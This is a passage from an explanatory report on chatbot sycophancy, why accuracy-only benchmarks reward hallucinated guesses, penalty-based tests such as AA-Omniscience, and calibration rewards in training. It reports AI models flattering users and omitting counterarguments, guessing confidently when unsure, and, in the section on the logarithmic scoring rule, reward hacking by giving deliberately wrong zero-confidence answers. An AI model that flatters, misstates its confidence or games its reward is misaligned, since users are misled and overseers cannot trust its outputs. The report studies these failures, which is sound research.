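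Few specialists expected this. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. The fair comparison with their predictions uses a smaller effect, a narrowing of 0.13, because the survey replaced three yes-or-no choices with participants' stated certainty. (Someone who already leans towards "yes" can't choose a stronger "yes", so those tasks make narrowing more likely.)

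A narrower gap isn't necessarily an improvement. For example, someone who meant to give a stranger $2 and gives $1.50 after a chat has not obviously made a better decision. The seven tasks with correct answers are more informative. On those tasks, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version reduced errors by less, although the difference between the two was not always significant, and it made people more certain of their answers than the ordinary one did. That combination is a drawback, even though people's choices did not become more extreme.

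### Why both results can hold

The two studies used different comparison groups. Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with a disapproving one, which they had told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They did not include a group that had no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann included such a group but did not test a disapproving chatbot. The table shows the results for each comparison, using the live chat results for the first study.

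| Comparison | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| More agreeable AI against less agreeable AI | Users 1.0 point surer of being right, on a 7-point scale | Choices 0.18 standard deviations further apart |
| Ordinary AI against no AI | No data | Choices 0.22 closer together |
| Very agreeable AI against no AI | No data | No detectable difference |

Both studies found that more sycophancy pushes people towards the positions they already held, and this is the only comparison that both made. They seem to conflict only if a reader takes the first study to show that talking to a chatbot makes people more self-righteous than they would otherwise have been, which it did not test.

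Without a comparison group of people who talked to nobody, it is unclear how much each chatbot changed people's ratings of themselves. The live chat figures imply average ratings of about 5.2 after the agreeable chatbot and 4.2 after the disapproving one. If people who talked to nobody would also have rated themselves 5.2, the disapproving chatbot caused the whole difference. If they would have rated themselves 4.2, the agreeable chatbot caused it.

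Some evidence favours the first possibility. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal dilemmas over three weeks with a chatbot that was affirming, neutral or challenging. People with the affirming chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. In a separate test with 1,099 participants, people who had a single conversation with the affirming chatbot did not blame the other party in a conflict more, or consider that party's perspective less, than people who had a neutral conversation.

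The separate test doesn't settle the matter, because it did not measure willingness to apologise. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. If so, a neutral chatbot is itself mildly agreeable and makes a poor baseline.

The right comparison also depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Somebody who asks an agreeable chatbot instead of a blunt friend misses out on a frank opinion, even if the chatbot doesn't change their mind. But blunt friends may be rarer than one would expect from reading Reddit. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, point out that arguing is the norm on Reddit, so its users are a poor stand-in for ordinary advisers. In their own experiment, people discussed a charitable donation with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant.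 The chatbot affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 47%. Outright challenges were rare in both groups, occurring in 0% of conversations with the chatbot and 3% of those with human advisers.

The subject of the advice probably matters too. A chatbot can explain how tax bands work to a user who may not know, but its only information about a quarrel is what one party has told it. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, but their moral tasks mostly involved choices like sharing money with strangers or contributing to a common fund. None required a participant to admit having wronged a friend. The researchers accept that sycophancy could do more harm where a person's identity or self-image is at stake.

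Money may explain at least part of the difference, since Cheng and colleagues asked people what they intended to do while Conlon and Schwardmann mostly observed choices with money at stake. People who say they won't apologise may later do so. The donation experiment gives this explanation some support. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and the average donation was £25.80 after advice from the chatbot, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, although the chatbot readily gave affirmation.

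However, the evidence that the chatbot had no effect compared with no advice is weak. The data were only about 2.4 times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one, and a fall of a few pounds in donations remains quite possible. Chatbots can also influence people's choices when money is at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot changed choices relative to the ordinary one, and most of those choices were paid.

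The most convincing explanation is that replies favouring the user's side also contain opposing arguments, which are more likely to be new to the user. Suppose the county engineer leans towards keeping the bridge open and the chatbot offers three arguments for and two against, roughly the balance of Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot. The engineer has probably thought of the three already, since they are why the engineer leans that way. The two against may be new, and if so, the reply moves the engineer away from keeping the bridge open, even though most of its arguments support doing so.

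Cheng and colleagues' agreeable chatbot offered much less of this, raising the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages. Yet they report that it endorsed users about as often as commercial models did, while Conlon and Schwardmann found their ordinary chatbot slightly more sycophantic than most of 54 other models. These findings can all be accurate, because a model can endorse a plan and still mention two arguments against it, which a count of endorsements would not include.

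Two further results fit this account. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared tasks and chatbots, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than the chatbot's level of agreement with them did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. In Cheng and colleagues' study, tone made no difference to people's judgements. Flattering language therefore seems a poor guide to whether a reply will distort a choice, and omitted counterarguments seem a better one.

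Accurate answers do not protect people if the chatbot withholds information they need. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people a puzzle with a hidden rule to discover, and compared feedback that confirmed their current guess with feedback that could show it was wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann read the results as evidence that AI use may strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information in favour of existing beliefs.

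An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would recruit people in the middle of a real quarrel and record how right they feel. They would randomly assign each person to talk to nobody, to write about the quarrel alone, or to talk to a chatbot that is critical, ordinary or strongly agreeable. In further groups, they would independently vary how many arguments the chatbot gives for the other side and how much praise it offers. A month later, they would ask both parties to the quarrel whether anyone had apologised.

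Independent readers would also need to hear both sides and judge who owed an apology. Without that judgment, nobody can tell whether a missing apology was a bad decision, and the conflicts in Cheng and colleagues' live chat were deliberately ambiguous. Giving the same groups a tax problem would show how much the effect depends on the subject. Each group would need about 400 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size Conlon and Schwardmann found.

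### Do users want more agreement?

Training on approval, such as OpenAI's thumbs-up reward, encourages sycophancy if people like agreeable advice. Whether such advice harms their decisions is a separate question.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones and were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. The researchers conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy.

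Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that people wanted a more sycophantic chatbot. After each conversation, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task, and the researchers acted on one of their answers for a random 1% of participants. People chose the more sycophantic version again 1.5 percentage points less often than the ordinary one, a borderline significant difference. They also rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. These differences are tiny, but if people strongly preferred extra flattery, the differences should have gone the other way. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised the share who wanted the same chatbot again by more than five percentage points.

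These findings are compatible if approval rises as a chatbot goes from critical to agreeable, then levels off near the point where commercial models already are. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested most of that range in one experiment. They used instructions to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was given only the task, two were made sycophantic to different degrees, and an "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. They first tested how each version responded to a user who kept insisting on a wrong answer, then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four.

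| Version | Accuracy after repeated pressure from the user | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Lowest for respect and satisfaction |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | Reference |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference from ordinary |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from ordinary |

On five-point scales, users rated the objective version 0.78 points below the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had drafted, and there was no detectable difference in the quality of the final emails. Users therefore approved of the objective version less than the others, but their ratings did not reflect its accuracy or the quality of people's work.

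The policy discussions had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a modest preference for extra flattery. Their instructions also changed both the chatbot's manner and its willingness to disagree. Users may have disliked how the objective version contradicted them more than the disagreement itself, and a politer version with the same opinions might have done better.

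In one study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried unlabeled affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one. Those people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. The researchers had used a second model to strip validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies, which probably made it less warm than the products people normally use. The result is therefore stronger evidence that people dislike losing ordinary warmth than that they want extra praise.

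If approval does level off, training on it would maintain sycophancy more than increase it. A developer would lose ratings by making a model more candid but gain little by making it more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann's survey of commercial models is consistent with this. All of the models raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but there was no clear upward trend since 2024.

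The GPT-4o update is evidence against a strict ceiling, because users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like a version that was more sycophantic than the one it replaced. They may have liked it for its other changes, though. An average can also hide differences between topics. People might want no extra agreement about their taxes but much more about their marriage, and a reward model trained on ratings of both could learn the difference.

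Lowering users' approval of a chatbot would not necessarily protect them from its influence either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, but did not detectably change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. However, everyone talked to the same sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment could not measure how much influence a warning could have removed.

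A developer with a large product could settle the dispute over demand. It would randomly assign users to versions of one model that range from critical to fawning but are equally polite. For several weeks, it would record users' ratings and continued use, separately for each subject. It would then fit a reward model to the ratings and train a new model against it, because a reward model can give high scores to extremes that the raters never asked for. If the new model ended up about as agreeable as today's products, that would show that approval-based training stops increasing flattery at around that level. If it became steadily more flattering, users' indifference to extra praise would not be enough to stop training from increasing it.

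## Tests that count only correct answers, and why they reward guessing

When a program grades a model against an answer key, the model can raise its score by guessing, though not by flattery. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives this reward for guessing as a main reason why language models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

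"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, an open model, was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

### Why guessing never loses

Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing has an expected score of *p* and abstaining scores 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero. A model that picks random birthdays for 3,650 people will get about ten right and about 3,640 wrong, and will score about ten points more than a model that answers "I don't know" every time.

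Kalai and colleagues prove that when a test gives credit only for correct answers, abstaining is never a model's best response, whatever probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. They call the proof trivial. To see how common such tests are, they examined ten popular ones, covering subjects from graduate science to software repair. Nine graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies from 1 to 10, and the rubric may still put "I don't know" below a passable reply that contains invented facts.

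OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, argues that accuracy leaderboards motivate developers to build models that guess, though it acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Training on checkable answers can encourage guessing more directly, because its reward often counts only correct answers, as these leaderboards do.

The post compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column of the table follows from the others.

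| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

o4-mini scores two points higher than the newer model on accuracy, but it answered three in four questions wrong. The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers, though its answers were still wrong more often than right.

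These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining. It also complicates the argument a little. OpenAI released a model that scored two points lower on accuracy than its predecessor, so developers evidently don't have to reward guessing, even if leaderboards may give them a reason to.

### Where the wrong answers come from

Guessing is a problem only if the model can generate plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues trace these falsehoods to pretraining and argue that they would arise even if the training text contained no errors.

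"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares writing true statements with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. In the sorting task, half the statements are true and half are random errors, and a statement counts as valid if the language model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that sorts badly must also write badly. Roughly, the share of errors in what it writes is at least twice the share it missorts, minus two corrections that are usually small. One correction accounts for questions with few possible wrong answers, and the other for poor calibration.

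Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones, and it seldom misspells. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, a model can do little better than a coin toss at telling true dates from false ones, and the lower bound on its rate of written errors approaches 100%. A related rule of thumb is that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

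The calibration term allows for a model that makes no errors because it replies "I don't know" to everything. Such a model is a poor match for the text that pretraining taught it to imitate, but later training can move a model away from that text. This is why Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. OpenAI adds that recognising ignorance can be easier for a weak model than for a strong one. A model that knows no Māori can simply say so, whereas one that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

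### Charging for errors

The proposed remedy is to give each question a confidence target, *t*. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above *t*, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

Suppose again that the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right. Its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

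This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above the target. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and one with a 60% chance has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this target, which must be a slip, since 2 belongs to a target of two thirds.)

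| Target | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The top row is the ordinary test, in which every guess raises the expected score. The target is the break-even probability from the bridge example, applied to answering questions. Answering corresponds to acting, a wrong answer to a false alarm, and the point lost by not answering a question one could have got right to a miss.

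A tiny penalty for wrong answers would reverse the SimpleQA ranking. Per hundred questions, o4-mini gave two more right answers than GPT-5-thinking-mini and 49 more wrong ones, so GPT-5-thinking-mini moves ahead if the test deducts more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer. With a penalty of 1 point, o4-mini would score −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4. Both would have scored higher by declining every question, which would earn zero, although nobody had told them about a penalty.

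Negative marking is an old practice. Indian entrance exams use it or have used it, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues also suggest that the instructions state a target, meaning how likely an answer should be to be right before a model gives it. If the target is unstated, a bold model scores best under some penalties and a cautious model under others, so no single model can score best under all of them. If it is stated, the best approach at every target is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds it. They call this behavioural calibration, and a tester can check it by running the same questions at several targets and comparing the errors.

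"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also recommends adding penalties for wrong answers to the tests developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, which grades software fixes. Developers can easily ignore a separate hallucination test if a model that does well on it scores lower on all the others.

The scheme has limitations, most of which its proposers acknowledge. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error does, but that harm depends on who is asking. An engineer who wants to know the grade of steel in a girder needs a higher confidence target than somebody settling a pub quiz. Right, wrong and "I don't know" are also crude categories for a biography with one false date, or for a reply that narrows the answer to two candidates. Web search reduces the number of questions a model can't answer, but when a search finds nothing useful, an ordinary test still rewards a guess.

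### A test with a penalty of one point

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, introduced a benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers two months after Kalai and colleagues' paper. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources and filtered out the easy and ambiguous ones. Models answer from memory, without search.

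A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question is about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply saying that the tested model would need to check a table counts as not attempted. Under the marking instructions, a reply that admits ignorance but suggests two possible names also counts as not attempted, even when one of the names is right. Someone with access to a library would find that reply much more useful than no answer, because they could look up both names.

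The main score awards 1 point for a correct answer, deducts 1 for an incorrect one and gives 0 for any other response, then scales the average to run from −100 to 100. With a penalty of 1, *t*/(1 − *t*) = 1, so the implied confidence target *t* is 0.5. The model isn't told this target, only that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, which is true for any penalty above zero. A model that answers at 30% confidence and one that answers only at 90% are both following the instructions, though neither policy has a higher expected score than answering only above 50%. Kalai and colleagues advise against leaving the target unstated in this way.

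Jackson and colleagues define the benchmark's second figure, the hallucination rate, as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partly or declined to answer. This rate is easily mistaken for the share of all questions that the model got wrong, or the share of its answers that were wrong.

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, shows the difference. Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato* reported that it answered 57% of the questions correctly, then the highest figure on record, and had a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 got 57 right and 37 wrong (86% of the other 43), and it abstained or gave a partial answer on the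 remaining 6. Its net score was about 20, and about 39% of its definite answers were wrong.

The table applies the same arithmetic to GPT-5.5 and the models that Artificial Analysis tested at the launch. The launch models' accuracies and hallucination rates come from Jackson and colleagues, except for Claude 4.1 Opus's hallucination rate, which comes from the launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). GPT-5.5's accuracy and hallucination rate come from Money.it. The other columns are calculated from these figures.

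| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 22% | 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 62% | −6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 6% | 20 |

GPT-5.5 has a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer left to get wrong. The rate measures how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. That is useful, but someone deciding how far to trust an answer also needs the other columns.

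Knowledge and restraint also seem largely separate. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models had more knowledge but did not consistently hallucinate less. The best model also varied by field, with Claude 4.1 Opus leading in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

Only three of the 36 models at launch scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues mention this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for an error, which implies a confidence target of one third. The low scores were arguably fair, at least for a user whom a false answer harms as much as a true one helps. If each error lost 3 points, even GPT-5.5 would score about −54, slightly below Claude 4.5 Haiku at about −50, despite answering more than three times as many questions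 correctly.

### The scores in late 2026

Models have since improved a great deal. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported that xAI's Grok 4.20 had a hallucination rate of 22%, a record low at the time. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from a new version of the test, which lowered most models' scores. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the new version with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

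Sources disagree on Carbon's hallucination rate. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) attributes its figure to Artificial Analysis, but Artificial Analysis' own page lists Carbon at 11% and a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%. Voss probably attached Argon's figure to Carbon. Voss may instead have used the share of all questions that Carbon answers wrongly, but that is about 4.6%, a slightly worse match. The 11% figure is safer. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) likewise calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon has the best net score, not the lowest hallucination rate.

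Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and gave no full answer to the remaining 37% or so. Claude Fable 5.1 got more right (68%), but its net score of 46 means that it also got about 22% wrong, so its hallucination rate was close to 70%. Argon was the most cautious. Its net score was not among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly, and it declined or only partly answered nearly all the others.

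Which of these is best depends on how much harm an error does. Carbon scores higher than Fable 5.1 if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point, and lower if the penalty is smaller. Fable 5.1 might be a reasonable choice for someone brainstorming drug target names to look up afterwards, but not for someone copying a dosage into a chart.

Kalai and colleagues' request that ordinary leaderboards penalize errors has had some success. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the company combines nine tests into its overall ranking. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination for another 5%, so developers who want to rank first now have a modest incentive to train models to decline to answer when unsure. Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard expert questions, where a wrong answer still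 scores the same as declining to answer.

### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

Confidence targets only work if a model that is told about a penalty takes it into account. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this and found that current models mostly don't.

Researchers told models that a right answer would earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer a penalty, which they varied from 0.1 to 100 points. They also asked the models how confident they were. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). With a penalty of 10, answering has a better expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 10/11, or about 91%. With a penalty of 100, the threshold is about 99%. A sensible model would decline most of the hard questions under these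 penalties.

The models kept answering nearly everything. Raising the penalty a thousandfold hardly changed how often they abstained or how confident they said they were. Explicitly telling them to use their stated confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then stopped letting the models decide whether to answer or abstain. They counted an answer only if the model's stated confidence met the correct threshold. The table gives results for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores adjust for the size of the penalty, and a model that always abstained would score 0.

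| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that fit the stated confidence | Score from its own choices | Score with the threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have a useful sense of their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. GPT-5-nano is a good example. Its average confidence was 51%, so it should almost never have answered, but its choices about whether to answer matched its confidence only 19% of the time. Applying the threshold removed nearly all of its losses.

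Qwen3-Next fits this pattern much less well. A model that reports 94% confidence has little reason to abstain when the threshold is 91%, but its confidence was too high by an average of 82 percentage points. Applying the threshold improved the scores of all ten models, but they all remained below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. Ignoring the penalty and overrating one's answers are separate faults, and both were common in the experiment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence a model states may differ from whatever internal signal governs its choice to answer.

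This result weakens the case for confidence targets less than it seems to, because Kalai and colleagues proposed changing what developers compete on, while Wang and colleagues tested models that had already finished training. If almost none of a model's tests and training rewards penalized errors, the model has had no chance to learn what a penalty means. Wang and colleagues offer much the same explanation. But the result does rule out a simpler version of the remedy, in which a user adds a line about penalties to a prompt and expects the model to be more cautious.

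Models would plausibly learn to use a stated target if developers trained them on it, but this remains largely a prediction. Yamin and colleagues showed that small models could learn from examples to detect whether a prompt included information on how bad errors would be. The AA-Omniscience results are also somewhat encouraging, since they show that developers can evidently produce models that hold back. Under the same kind of mild instruction, models range from GPT-5.5, which almost always answers, to Carbon, which declines to answer over a third of the questions and is seldom wrong on the rest.

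But a model may decline to answer when it is unsure without adjusting its threshold to the situation. One that always declines below 80% confidence will answer too rarely in a pub quiz and too readily when asked about a dosage. A test with a single, unstated penalty can't distinguish this model from one that adjusts, but running AA-Omniscience several times with different stated confidence targets would. A model that adjusts should answer nearly everything at a target of 0 and progressively less at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, while the share of its answers that are correct should rise.

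The builder of a decision-support tool can use Wang and colleagues' threshold without retraining the model. The software asks the model for an answer and a confidence, and shows the answer only if the confidence reaches a level that the hospital or county has chosen. Somebody then has to decide how serious an error is, which is better than leaving that to the model. But the method depends on how accurate the confidence figure is, and for a model like Qwen3-Next, a 91% threshold would let most of the wrong answers through.

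## Training a model to state honest confidence

A confidence threshold works only if the confidence is accurate, so Damani and colleagues rewarded accurate confidence during training. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons about a question, answers it, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. It earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then loses the Brier score of *q*, which is the squared difference between *q* and that 1 or 0.

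### Why honest confidence earns the most

A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², which simplifies to 2*q* − *q*², and a wrong answer earns −*q*². If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p*(2*q* − *q*²) − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

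| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

A model that honestly states its probability *p* of being right scores *p*² on average. This score rises with *p*, so the model should also pick the answer most likely to be right. With honest confidence, an answer with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.09 on average, compared with 0.36 for one with a 60% chance.

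Without the point for correctness, the model could avoid any calibration penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, while an honest answer at 60% confidence would lose 0.24 on average. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and rewarded only its calibration. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. One point is the smallest reward for a correct answer that prevents this. With only half a point, a deliberately wrong answer would still score higher on average than an honest one with less than a 50% chance of being right.

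The logarithmic loss is also a proper scoring rule, but with it a deliberately wrong answer can still score higher than an honest one. It penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A surely wrong answer stated at 0% confidence again scores 0. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly stated at 50%, earns half a point on average and loses 0.69, for a total of about −0.19. The deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Raising the reward for a right answer to 5 points would shrink that range to chances below about 2%, but no finite reward removes it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

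Damani and colleagues built a guessing game to see whether a model would exploit this. Each model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five possible results and unknown odds, then had to predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1" with zero confidence. The model trained with the logarithmic rule did that nearly every time and never predicted a draw correctly. The model trained with the Brier score kept guessing, with 34% accuracy.

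On ordinary questions, the logarithmic rule led to slightly worse accuracy and calibration but did not cause this collapse. The game's instructions described the escape, while a model answering ordinary questions would have to discover it.

### What the experiments found

Damani and colleagues measured calibration mainly by expected calibration error. They sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence, took the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averaged the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. For example, suppose a tool gives 60 answers at 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives 40 answers at 55% confidence and gets 60% of them right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

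Zero is perfect, but a tool that always states its average accuracy also gets zero, so the measure needs AUROC beside it.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. Each of the 20,000 training questions came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both necessary paragraphs, a third had one and a third had neither, so low confidence was often justified. The researchers then tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six other tests of general knowledge, science, common sense and mathematics.

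| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model to judge the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

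The model trained only on correctness had a calibration error of about 0.37, which is what a model with 63% accuracy would have if it gave 100% confidence every time. RLCR nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA. The 0.9-point difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error, which is about three points for each figure. On the other tests, RLCR more than halved the calibration error, but the remaining average gap of 21 percentage points is still large.

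The second model in the table is as large as the first and learns to predict whether the first model's answers are right. It did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, and when the researchers repeated the experiment with mathematics, it ranked answers better than RLCR did (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). But it takes more computing power to run, and its confidence was less reliable on unfamiliar tests.

RLCR models also write an analysis of their doubts, which could account for some of the improvement, but most of it came from the reward. When the researchers asked the correctness-only model for the same analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

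One test question was who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The model trained only for correctness answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence and the caveat that he was not well known in oceanography. Both answers were wrong, but only the RLCR model's answer gave the reader a reason to check it.

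The method works better on some models than on others. On HotpotQA, it cut the calibration error of another small model, OLMo 2, from 0.38 to 0.09, but it cut Qwen3-8B's only from 0.36 to 0.23. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports several attempts to use a similar reward on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In the longest attempt, average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples, from the same starting point, reduced the calibration error to 0.03. The researchers had tuned the reinforcement learning only lightly, so their result shows that calibration is not easy to achieve, but it does not show that the method fails on larger models.

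One possible reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already sometimes does. If nearly all its replies give a confidence of about 90%, training has few cautious replies to reward.

### Does honesty cost accuracy?

In theory, the calibration term does not reduce accuracy, because the answer most likely to be correct also earns the highest expected reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this the right incentive but not a guarantee, because limited data, imperfect optimisation and unfamiliar questions can all keep a real model from reaching the ideal.

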